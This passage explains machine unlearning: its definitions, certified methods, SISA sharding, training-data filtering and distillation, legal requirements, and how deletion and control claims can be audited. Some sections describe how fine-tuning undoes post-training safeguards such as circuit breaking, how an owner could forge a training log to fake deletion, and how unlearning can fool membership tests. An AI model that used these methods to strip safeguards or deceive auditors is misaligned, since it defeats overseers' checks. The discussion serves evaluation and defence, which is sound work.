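Even a perfect deletion doesn't remove old copies of the model, and comparing an old copy with the new one can reveal the deleted data. If deleting one of five values lowers their average from 10 to 5, someone who knows both averages and both counts can calculate that the deleted value was 5 × 10 − 4 × 5 = 30, without knowing any of the other values. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) warns that retraining leaves this risk for any model that an attacker can access both before and after the deletion.

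### Exact unlearning

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. A definition of deletion therefore has to compare probabilities. Let D be the training data, u the example to delete, and D∖u the data without it. A is the training algorithm, and M is the procedure that removes u from the trained model. M performs exact unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

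P(M(A(D), D, u) ∈ T) = P(A(D∖u) ∈ T).

This means that every possible outcome is as likely after the deletion as it would be after training without the example. For instance, T might be the set of all models that correctly complete the address of the woman at 14 Mill Lane. If 2% of models trained without her record would complete it correctly, then 2% of models produced by the deletion procedure should too.

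Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically. Some simple models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, can also meet it easily. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores a list of its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, so the owner only has to remove the example from the list. Large networks have no such list, and Sekhari and colleagues note that retraining one can take weeks and cost millions.

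### Certified unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the definition by letting the two probabilities differ by a limited factor:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, u) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖u) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

This condition must hold for every dataset, every example in it and every set T. With ε = 0, the deletion is exact. With ε = 0.1, the ratio must lie between 0.905 and 1.105. If 20% of retrained models would produce a certain output, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must produce it too.

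ε also limits what an observer can learn. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model was retrained without the woman's record and that it went through the deletion procedure. With ε = 0.1, no inspection of the model can make them more than 52.5% sure of either. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes e^ε as a bound on the probability of telling the two models apart, but it is really a bound on the ratio between two probabilities.

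A weaker version, (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, allows a small additional difference:

P(M(A(D), D, u) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖u) ∈ T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The definition guarantees little unless δ is very small. For example, a company that ignored each deletion request with probability 1%, and retrained from scratch otherwise, would satisfy it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

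Sekhari and colleagues use a slightly different comparison. Their procedure M receives the set U of examples to delete, the trained model and some stored statistics s, such as a mean. They require

P(M(U, A(D), s(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(∅, A(D∖U), s(D∖U)) ∈ T) + δ,

and again the same with the sides exchanged. ∅ is an empty deletion request, so the retrained model also goes through the procedure. This lets the owner train the original model without added randomness and add noise only in M.

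None of these definitions requires the model to be useful, so an owner could satisfy all of them with training and deletion procedures that always return the same worthless model. Sekhari and colleagues therefore also ask how many examples an owner can delete before the model's error on new data rises too far. One way to meet their definition is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. For convex losses, a method based on differential privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d examples, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of weights. Their own method can delete about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 weights, the first method can delete about 10,000 examples and the second about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

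### Why being close to the retrained model isn't enough

Suppose an approximate method changes the stored mean from 10 to 5.01. Someone who knows the four remaining values knows that retraining would have given exactly 5. They can infer from the extra 0.01 that the training data once included another value, probably a large one. Guo and colleagues make the same point with a regression in which each example has its own weight. If the weight is zero when the example is left out of training, any nonzero weight, however small, shows that the example was included.

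Certified methods hide this remainder by adding noise. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a standard formula for the amount. If the updated weights are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, the noise added to each weight needs a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 48 times Δ. A gap of 0.01 in the stored mean would need noise of about 0.48, or almost 10% of the correct answer. With more data, less noise is usually needed. Guo and colleagues update a linear model with one Newton step, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and moves to that function's minimum. The error this leaves shrinks quickly as the training set grows.

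Each deletion weakens the guarantee. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions. In their purely ε-certified version, noise chosen to give ε = 0.1 for one deletion guarantees only ε = 1 after ten. This raises an observer's maximum possible confidence from 52.5% to 73%.

The main obstacle for neural networks is finding Δ. Basaran and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Theoretical work such as *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) still relies on this assumption, but the loss of a large language model doesn't satisfy it. An owner who applies the same update to such a model may get a good result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

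A certificate may also cover only part of a network. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) splits a network into a feature extractor and a final linear classifier. It reduces the correlations between features, which is meant to keep the model accurate when the data change, and then applies the Newton update only to the classifier. If the deleted example helped train the extractor, its influence there remains even after the correlations are reduced.

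### Erasing a concept doesn't delete data

The weight edits described at the beginning have the same limitation. Let W be a weight matrix and Wᵣ the matrix the owner would have obtained by training with the same random choices but without the woman's record. Call the difference E, so that W = Wᵣ + E. Projecting out the address direction v gives

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)Wᵣ + (I − vvᵀ)E.

The second term is what remains of her record's influence. Suppose one column of E is (1, 0), and v is (0.6, 0.8) as in the toy model. The projection removes (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has 80% of the original length. The first term also makes the edited model differ from the retrained one, because the projection removes what everyone else's addresses contributed along v.

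Adding an eraser can create a new dependence on the record. LEACE calculates its edit from the means and covariances of labelled examples. If the woman's record is one of those examples, both the weights and the eraser depend on her data. The owner would then have to delete her record from the examples and refit the eraser.

Run-time edits don't change W, so a steering vector that stops a model from writing addresses is like the filter that blocked answers about 30.

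### Deleting data doesn't erase a concept

A model can still have a concept after training examples of it are deleted, because other examples can teach the same concept. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs in which the character appears, for example from visits to Disney World. The model can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked. Because CommonCanvas never trained on the copyrighted images, it is equivalent to a model retrained without them, yet it still has the concept.

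The vision transformer fine-tuned again without any CIFAR-10 birds is a similar case, since its pretraining data probably contained many other birds.

A model can also reveal something about a person whose data it was never trained on. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model someone's address and demographic details and asks about that person's health. If the model was trained on data about similar people, it may guess correctly. Retraining without the person's record wouldn't prevent this, because the guess comes from other people's data and from the prompt.

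These examples count against using outputs to test for deletion, because a model may still draw Mickey Mouse after the relevant training data have been correctly deleted, or refuse to draw him despite having been trained on every Disney film.

### When an edit could help

An edit can amount to deletion when the information it removes came only from the deleted examples. In the matrix equation, W′ equals Wᵣ only when everything the record contributed lies along v and nothing else in the training data contributed along v.

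In the regression of Guo and colleagues, each example has its own weight, which training leaves at zero if the example is missing. Without a penalty on large weights, the other weights don't depend on how many examples there are. Setting one example's weight to zero then gives exactly the model that retraining without that example would give.

A large network could come close to this for a memorised detail. The number 14 may have come from the woman's record alone, and an edit might remove the model's ability to supply it without affecting other addresses. The edited model would then match the retrained model on that detail. But the edit wouldn't undo the record's other effects. Her record also slightly changed how the model handles names, streets and punctuation, and every later training step started from the changed weights.

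The edit can also go too far. A retrained model might give "14" a probability of 1% as the house number, about the same as "12" or "16". If the edited model gives "14" a probability of one in a million, anyone who compares the probabilities can see which number the owner tried to remove. Clamping a feature to a large negative value, or training a model to make an answer less likely, could easily leave such a trace. To use the special case, the owner therefore needs evidence about what a retrained model would do, and a low score on the deleted information doesn't provide it.

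### What the final model can't prove

Testing the final model can disprove a deletion claim, but proving the claim is much harder. If the model reliably completes the woman's house number, and that number appeared only in her record, the owner hasn't deleted the record.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that different datasets can produce the same model. A stored mean of 10 might come from the original five values or from 7 and 13, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the data included a 30. Likewise, an auditor can't tell from a network's weights which examples produced them.

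The owner might offer more evidence, such as a log of the training run that lists the weights at each step and the small batch of examples used to reach the next step. An auditor can repeat any step and check that it gives the recorded result. If the deleted example appears in none of the batches, the log seems to prove that the owner trained without it.

Thudi and colleagues show how an owner could forge such a log. Suppose each step moves a stored number towards the average of a batch, and one real batch was {2, 30}. If the dataset also contains 12 and 20, the owner can replace the batch with {12, 20} in the log. Both batches average 16, so they produce the same step. Once the owner has replaced every batch that contained the 30, the log passes the check even though the model hasn't changed.

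The forger doesn't need an exact match, because the same neural network calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware and the auditor has to accept small discrepancies. The owner also has the real log and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, suitable replacements for these steps exist in the usual batch-based training. They also report that such replacements can be found for standard models and datasets.

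They conclude that definitions based on closeness to a retrained model are wrong, because an owner could satisfy them without doing anything. That is true of a definition that requires only that training without the example *could* have produced the same weights. The definitions of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues are stricter because they compare probabilities. Retraining on 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 5 every time, so an owner who keeps the 10 does not meet these definitions, even though other data could have produced a 10.

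But Thudi and colleagues are still right that even a certified method needs someone to verify that the owner ran it, because a probability describes a procedure, and a set of weights is only one result of that procedure. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces a proof that it ran correctly on stated inputs. An auditor would still have to check that those inputs contained no other copy of the record, because the proof can't show that.

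### Membership-inference tests

Testers without access to the training process often use membership inference, in which they try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the example. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, so a loss below some threshold counts as a sign of membership.

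A certificate limits how well any test of this kind can tell deletion from retraining. Suppose a test flags 1% of models retrained without a record. If the deletion procedure meets a certificate of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the test can flag at most 1.105% of the models the procedure produces. If it flags 10% of them, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so the claim of 0.1 is false. Membership inference can therefore refute a certificate, but a failed attack can't confirm one, because a better attack might succeed.

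A test may also fail to detect a record because the model never memorised it. In that case, the test may do no better than chance even on the original model, so a chance-level result after deletion is no evidence that the deletion worked. Testers should therefore report the result for the original model as well.

Calculating those percentages properly requires many retrained models, which takes a lot of computation. A test that needs less computation uses one model and averages over many deleted records, but the average can hide the people most at risk. Suppose the owner deletes 10,000 records, but the model still retains information about 100 of them. A test that always detects those 100 and classifies the rest at random, with a 50% chance of being right on each, is right about 50.5% of the deleted records. That is close to the 50% expected from chance, although 100 people's data are still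 exposed.

The choice of comparison records can also make the results misleading. If the deleted articles are from 2019 and the comparison articles are from 2024, the test may only be detecting the difference in age. A record that was never in the training data can appear to have been there because the data contained a near-copy. The best control is a model retrained without the deleted records and tested on those same records.

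Some unlearning methods can defeat a simple test by raising the loss too far. Suppose the loss on a record was 0.2 before unlearning, and models that never saw the record have losses between 2.5 and 3.5. Gradient ascent might raise the loss to 9. Someone checking only for low losses would conclude that the record wasn't in the training data, even though 9 is far above the normal range for models that never saw it. Testers should therefore look for values that are unusual in either direction. An output filter can also defeat the test by hiding the probabilities while leaving the weights unchanged.

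### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds. One is that they have withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. Another is that the data were processed unlawfully, as Velli (2024) notes in a commentary on how the law applies to AI. The right has exceptions, including for legal obligations and some research. The article doesn't mention trained models. Bogen and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often assume it covers them, but that lawyers and policymakers are still debating whether it does.

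In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considers that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that authorities should assess claims of anonymity case by case. According to GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people whose data went into it, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their data by querying it.

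Anonymity is a different standard from equivalence to retraining. A mean of a million salaries depends on each salary, but someone would need to know the other 999,999 to recover one exactly. A model consisting only of this mean might well count as anonymous even though its owner has deleted nothing. A language model retrained without one woman's record, however, may still reveal the data of thousands of other people, and so not be anonymous. Developers shouldn't present evidence for one standard as evidence for the other.

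Anonymity matters most when the original training was unlawful. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training shouldn't affect later use of a model if the owner has since anonymised the model and can show that the later use involves no personal data. The law firm adds that authorities can choose among measures such as fines, temporary limits on processing and orders to erase unlawfully processed data.

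Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models as well as individual records. Sekhari and colleagues cite a 2021 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission required a company to delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts. Deleting a model avoids the technical problem of removing one person's influence from it, but also destroys what it learned from everyone else's data.

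### When suppressing outputs may be enough

Bogen and colleagues argue that many people who ask for unlearning want to control a model's outputs, so removing training data may be the wrong goal. This is a serious objection to treating retraining as the only acceptable remedy. Whether suppressing outputs is enough depends on the harm the request is meant to prevent.

Output suppression may be enough when the aim is to stop the public from finding information. In a 2019 case about requests to remove links from Google's search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, using measures that prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression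 as the closest equivalent for AI models. The comparison has limits because the case was about how widely a search engine must remove links, and a link in an index is much easier to identify than one record's influence on a neural network.

Suppressing a model's answer may be the only useful remedy for a harmful inference. If the model guesses someone's health from other people's data, there is no record of that person to delete, but blocking the answer at least addresses the harm. If the owner has stored the guess as new data about the person, the owner may also have to delete the stored guess.

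A filter may also help prevent outputs that are too similar to a copyrighted work, but courts would have to decide whether its error rate is acceptable. No filter can apply the legal test reliably, because whether two works are too similar and whether a copy is fair use depend on context the system usually doesn't have.

There are practical reasons to accept suppression too. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with a possible extension, and an owner can't retrain a large model for each request in that time. Some laws make allowances when deletion would take disproportionate effort. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators could ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, instead of demanding perfect results. An owner could add a filter immediately and leave the record out of the next training run.

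Bogen and colleagues point out that blocking outputs may be irrelevant to a complaint that a model's owner used data without consent, since the person objects to the training itself. Suppression is also not enough where a law explicitly requires removal, and it may not be enough where the training data contained illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse. A filter also doesn't help once the owner has published the weights.

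A filter can also conflict with the deletion request it is meant to satisfy. The system has to recognise "14 Mill Lane" to block it, so the owner may have to keep the woman's address on a list after promising to delete it.

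## What to use when a stronger claim is needed, and how to word it

Fully retraining without someone's data deletes that data from any kind of model, provided that the model's owner first finds every copy. Because it is so expensive, researchers have looked for ways to retrain less.

### Retraining one shard at a time

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The owner splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each, sharing nothing between the models during training. The system combines their predictions by majority vote or averaging. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

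Suppose the owner splits a million records into ten equal shards. Deleting one record then means retraining on 99,999 records instead of 999,999, which takes about a tenth of the computation. If ten deletion requests arrive one at a time and the owner handles each immediately, the retraining processes about a million records in total, the same as one full retraining. Ten full retrainings would process ten times as many.

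Sharding saves less retraining when the owner handles deletion requests in batches, because one full retraining can also handle a whole batch. With ten shards, the probability that a given shard contains none of the records in K random requests is 0.9ᴷ. The owner would therefore have to retrain on an average of 65% of the data for ten requests and 96% for 30. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the savings disappear once there are about three times as many requests as shards. They cite research suggesting that people request deletion of only about one record in a million, in which case the savings would usually hold.

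Slicing reduces the compute needed for retraining a little further. The owner trains each model on one slice of its shard, saves a copy, adds the next slice and continues. If the record is in the seventh slice, retraining can start from the copy saved after the sixth. The later stages take the most compute because they use all the slices so far, so slicing reduces retraining compute by at most a third on average. With ten slices in each of the ten shards, one deletion takes about 7% of the compute of a full retraining.

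SISA reduces accuracy because each model sees less data. On a simple dataset of shopping records, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image, 20 shards leave each model about 64 images per class. The correct label was among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, and handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining.

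Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the loss in accuracy to about four points with ten shards of a smaller image collection. However, the deletion guarantee then covers only the smaller collection, because every shard's model depends on the ImageNet data. A language model has the same problem if the record to be deleted was in its pretraining data. Sharding that data would mean pretraining ten weaker models and running all ten for every answer.

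SISA's exact guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on the models they have seen. If people ask for deletion because of what a model wrote about them, their requests may depend on how the owner split the data. If they do, the remaining shards are no longer a random split of the remaining records. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a modified scheme that draws shards independently of one another and has a guarantee that covers such requests.

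Random shards help little when deleting a whole class, because nearly every shard will contain examples of it. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) therefore divides an image classifier's data into structured subsets, so that removing a class affects only some parts of the system.

### Certified methods and deep networks

SISA doesn't need a strongly convex loss, unlike certified methods such as the one by Basaran and colleagues. Their proof also requires limits on how quickly the loss, its slope and its curvature can change.

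Deep networks break the convexity assumption. Swapping two different units in the same layer of a trained network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes or its loss. If the original weights were a minimum, the new ones are too, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

This matters because the amount of noise depends on how much the loss curves upwards where it is flattest. Basaran and colleagues bound the distance to the retrained weights, and one term in their bound is divided by the cube of that curvature. Halving the curvature makes the term eight times as large, and with zero curvature there is no bound. Their method lets an owner who no longer has the training data use similar data instead, but the guarantee weakens if the owner can only estimate how similar the two datasets are.

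Certified methods therefore suit simple models, or a simple final layer on top of a network that never saw the deleted record.

### Filtering the training data

Deleting individual records does little for a developer who wants a model to know nothing about biological weapons, because thousands of documents may teach the subject. Filtering removes those documents before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered text. A keyword search flagged documents containing several terms related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. The weaker filter passed the documents flagged in the final phase to a classifier, which kept almost half. Filtering used less than 1% as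 much computation as training.

They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. They removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. In the second format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

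O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

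Filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer, so a search tool might supply what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer. Filtering seems to work better for specialised facts than for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

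Ten thousand steps is also not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But they acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attack could recover.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. SAE features helped them label a sample of tokens as medical or not, and they trained a classifier that takes little compute on those labels to filter the rest. The features helped choose the training data, so the result doesn't depend on an edit that someone could switch off.

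For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens set medical ability back so far that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. An attacker needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance by fine-tuning a filtered model as to restore it in a model unlearned with RMU.

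Linear probes could nevertheless distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. As with the pictures of birds, a probe can detect a topic in a model that has learned little about it.

These results come from fairly small models and a substitute subject. Small increases in the labelling error rate made filtering much less effective, and Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn from the few passages the filter misses. They say that filtering "should not be the *only* safeguard".

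### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A developer whose model is already trained could train a new network to imitate an unlearned version of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why the network should be new. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the difference was close to zero.

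When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialised network trained to match the same predictions learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs even though one retains a skill that a little training brings back.

Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, first suppresses the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning. It then changes the weights θ to

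θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. Finally, the damaged network learns to match the predictions of the suppressed one. A larger α makes the lost ability harder to relearn but takes more training to repair.

At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But this result comes from tests on Korean and arithmetic in small models. On the WMDP questions, UNDO made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model slower to relearn but lowered its MMLU score by almost five points. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair.

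Distillation is evidence that the new network lacks the knowledge, but not that the data was deleted. The new network learns from predictions that the old training data helped shape, so traces of a deleted record could reach it.

### Limits outside the model

A control claim can also rest on what the system around the model allows. If a steered assistant has no access to a company's payment system, it can't transfer money through that system even if the steering fails. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is logged in. Access limits can fail too, but a tester can check them with the edit switched off, so this evidence doesn't depend on the edit working.

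### An invented audit

The following case is invented. A chat model sometimes writes people's home addresses, and its developer adds a run-time edit at layer 5 to erase the concept "address". Half of the sentences used to test the probes contain an address, so guessing scores 50%. The audit finds that:

- a linear probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%
- a small nonlinear network still detects addresses with 70% accuracy
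- the model writes no home address on any of 1,000 test prompts
- the weights are unchanged.

The developer makes all three claims about the edit.

**The diagnostic claim is unproven.** The audit doesn't include how often the unedited model wrote addresses on the same prompts. If it never did, the edit may have changed nothing. Even if it wrote addresses 300 times and the edit stopped it, a random edit that disturbs the model equally might have done the same. The developer needs to compare the edited model with both the unedited model and a randomly edited one before saying that the behaviour depends on the erased direction.

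The probes support the narrower claim that the edit removed the linear signal the first probe used at layer 5, but not all information about addresses. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the nonlinear network is always right on 40% of sentences and performs at chance on the rest. That accuracy doesn't show that the model's later layers use the remaining information.

With no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below about 0.3%. That may be enough for a developer whose stated limit is 1%, if the judge detects every address and the edit has no harmful side effects. The control claim doesn't cover people who are trying to extract addresses, or anyone who has the weights and can run them without the edit.

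The deletion claim is false because the weights still depend on every training example that shaped them. It would still be false if the nonlinear network had also scored 50%.

The evidence permits the following sentence:

> With the edit running, a linear probe at layer 5 detects addresses no better than chance, but a small nonlinear network detects them with 70% accuracy. The edited model wrote no home addresses on 1,000 test prompts, so its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. No training data have been deleted.

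### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on this feature on the tested inputs | Editing the feature changes the behaviour much more than equally disruptive control edits do | Control edits have the same effect |
| Linear predictors cannot detect the concept at this layer | New linear probes do no better than guessing on fresh data | A linear probe succeeds |
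| The edit keeps behaviour within stated limits | An upper bound on failures below the limit for each group of users, tests by attackers, and checks for side effects | Failures above the limit in any group, or serious side effects |
| The model lacks the knowledge | It does no better than a model trained without the subject, even after attacks and further training | It recovers answers much faster than that model |
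| The model no longer depends on certain examples | Verified retraining of everything they influenced, or a certificate whose assumptions hold | Unchanged weights that those examples helped to shape, or recovery of a detail found only in them |

Broad claims may need splitting further, because "steering worked" can mean several things. Luo and colleagues tested several of these meanings separately and got different results. On a separate set of questions, steering against sycophancy shifted the scores as intended only in Qwen3-14B, and the gain in accuracy did not carry over in either Qwen or DeepSeek. Human ratings of free-form answers supported better factual correction in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

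### How much proof a safeguard needs

Some researchers and developers object to holding edits to such standards. They argue that no deployed safeguard has been proven to always work, so rejecting every unproven one would leave users with less protection. They would count an edit that prevents many bad answers with few side effects as one layer of protection among several. O'Brien and colleagues take this approach to filtering and circuit breaking, which they call "useful – but not unbreakable".

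Others hold that the word "guarantee" needs stated conditions and a proof or bound, because people will rely on a guarantee in situations that nobody tested. Bourtoule and colleagues, who are especially strict about deletion, reject differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning because it limits each example's influence without reducing it to zero. Certified unlearning is less strict and allows a small difference from retraining, but it still requires the owner to state and prove a bound.

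Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose steering misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If every request that the filter misses also gets past the steering, 5% get through, and the steering adds nothing. Developers need to test layers together, as the combined attack that defeated both filtering and circuit breaking shows.

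Both sides let the required evidence depend on the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues don't present their attack tests as proof of the worst case. Bourtoule and colleagues say that their own standard is far stricter than necessary for repairing a model after someone has planted harmful training data, where restoring accuracy is enough. In the invented audit, the developer could keep the edit as one layer of protection and publish the result of the 1,000 prompts, but under either position, it could not call the addresses deleted.
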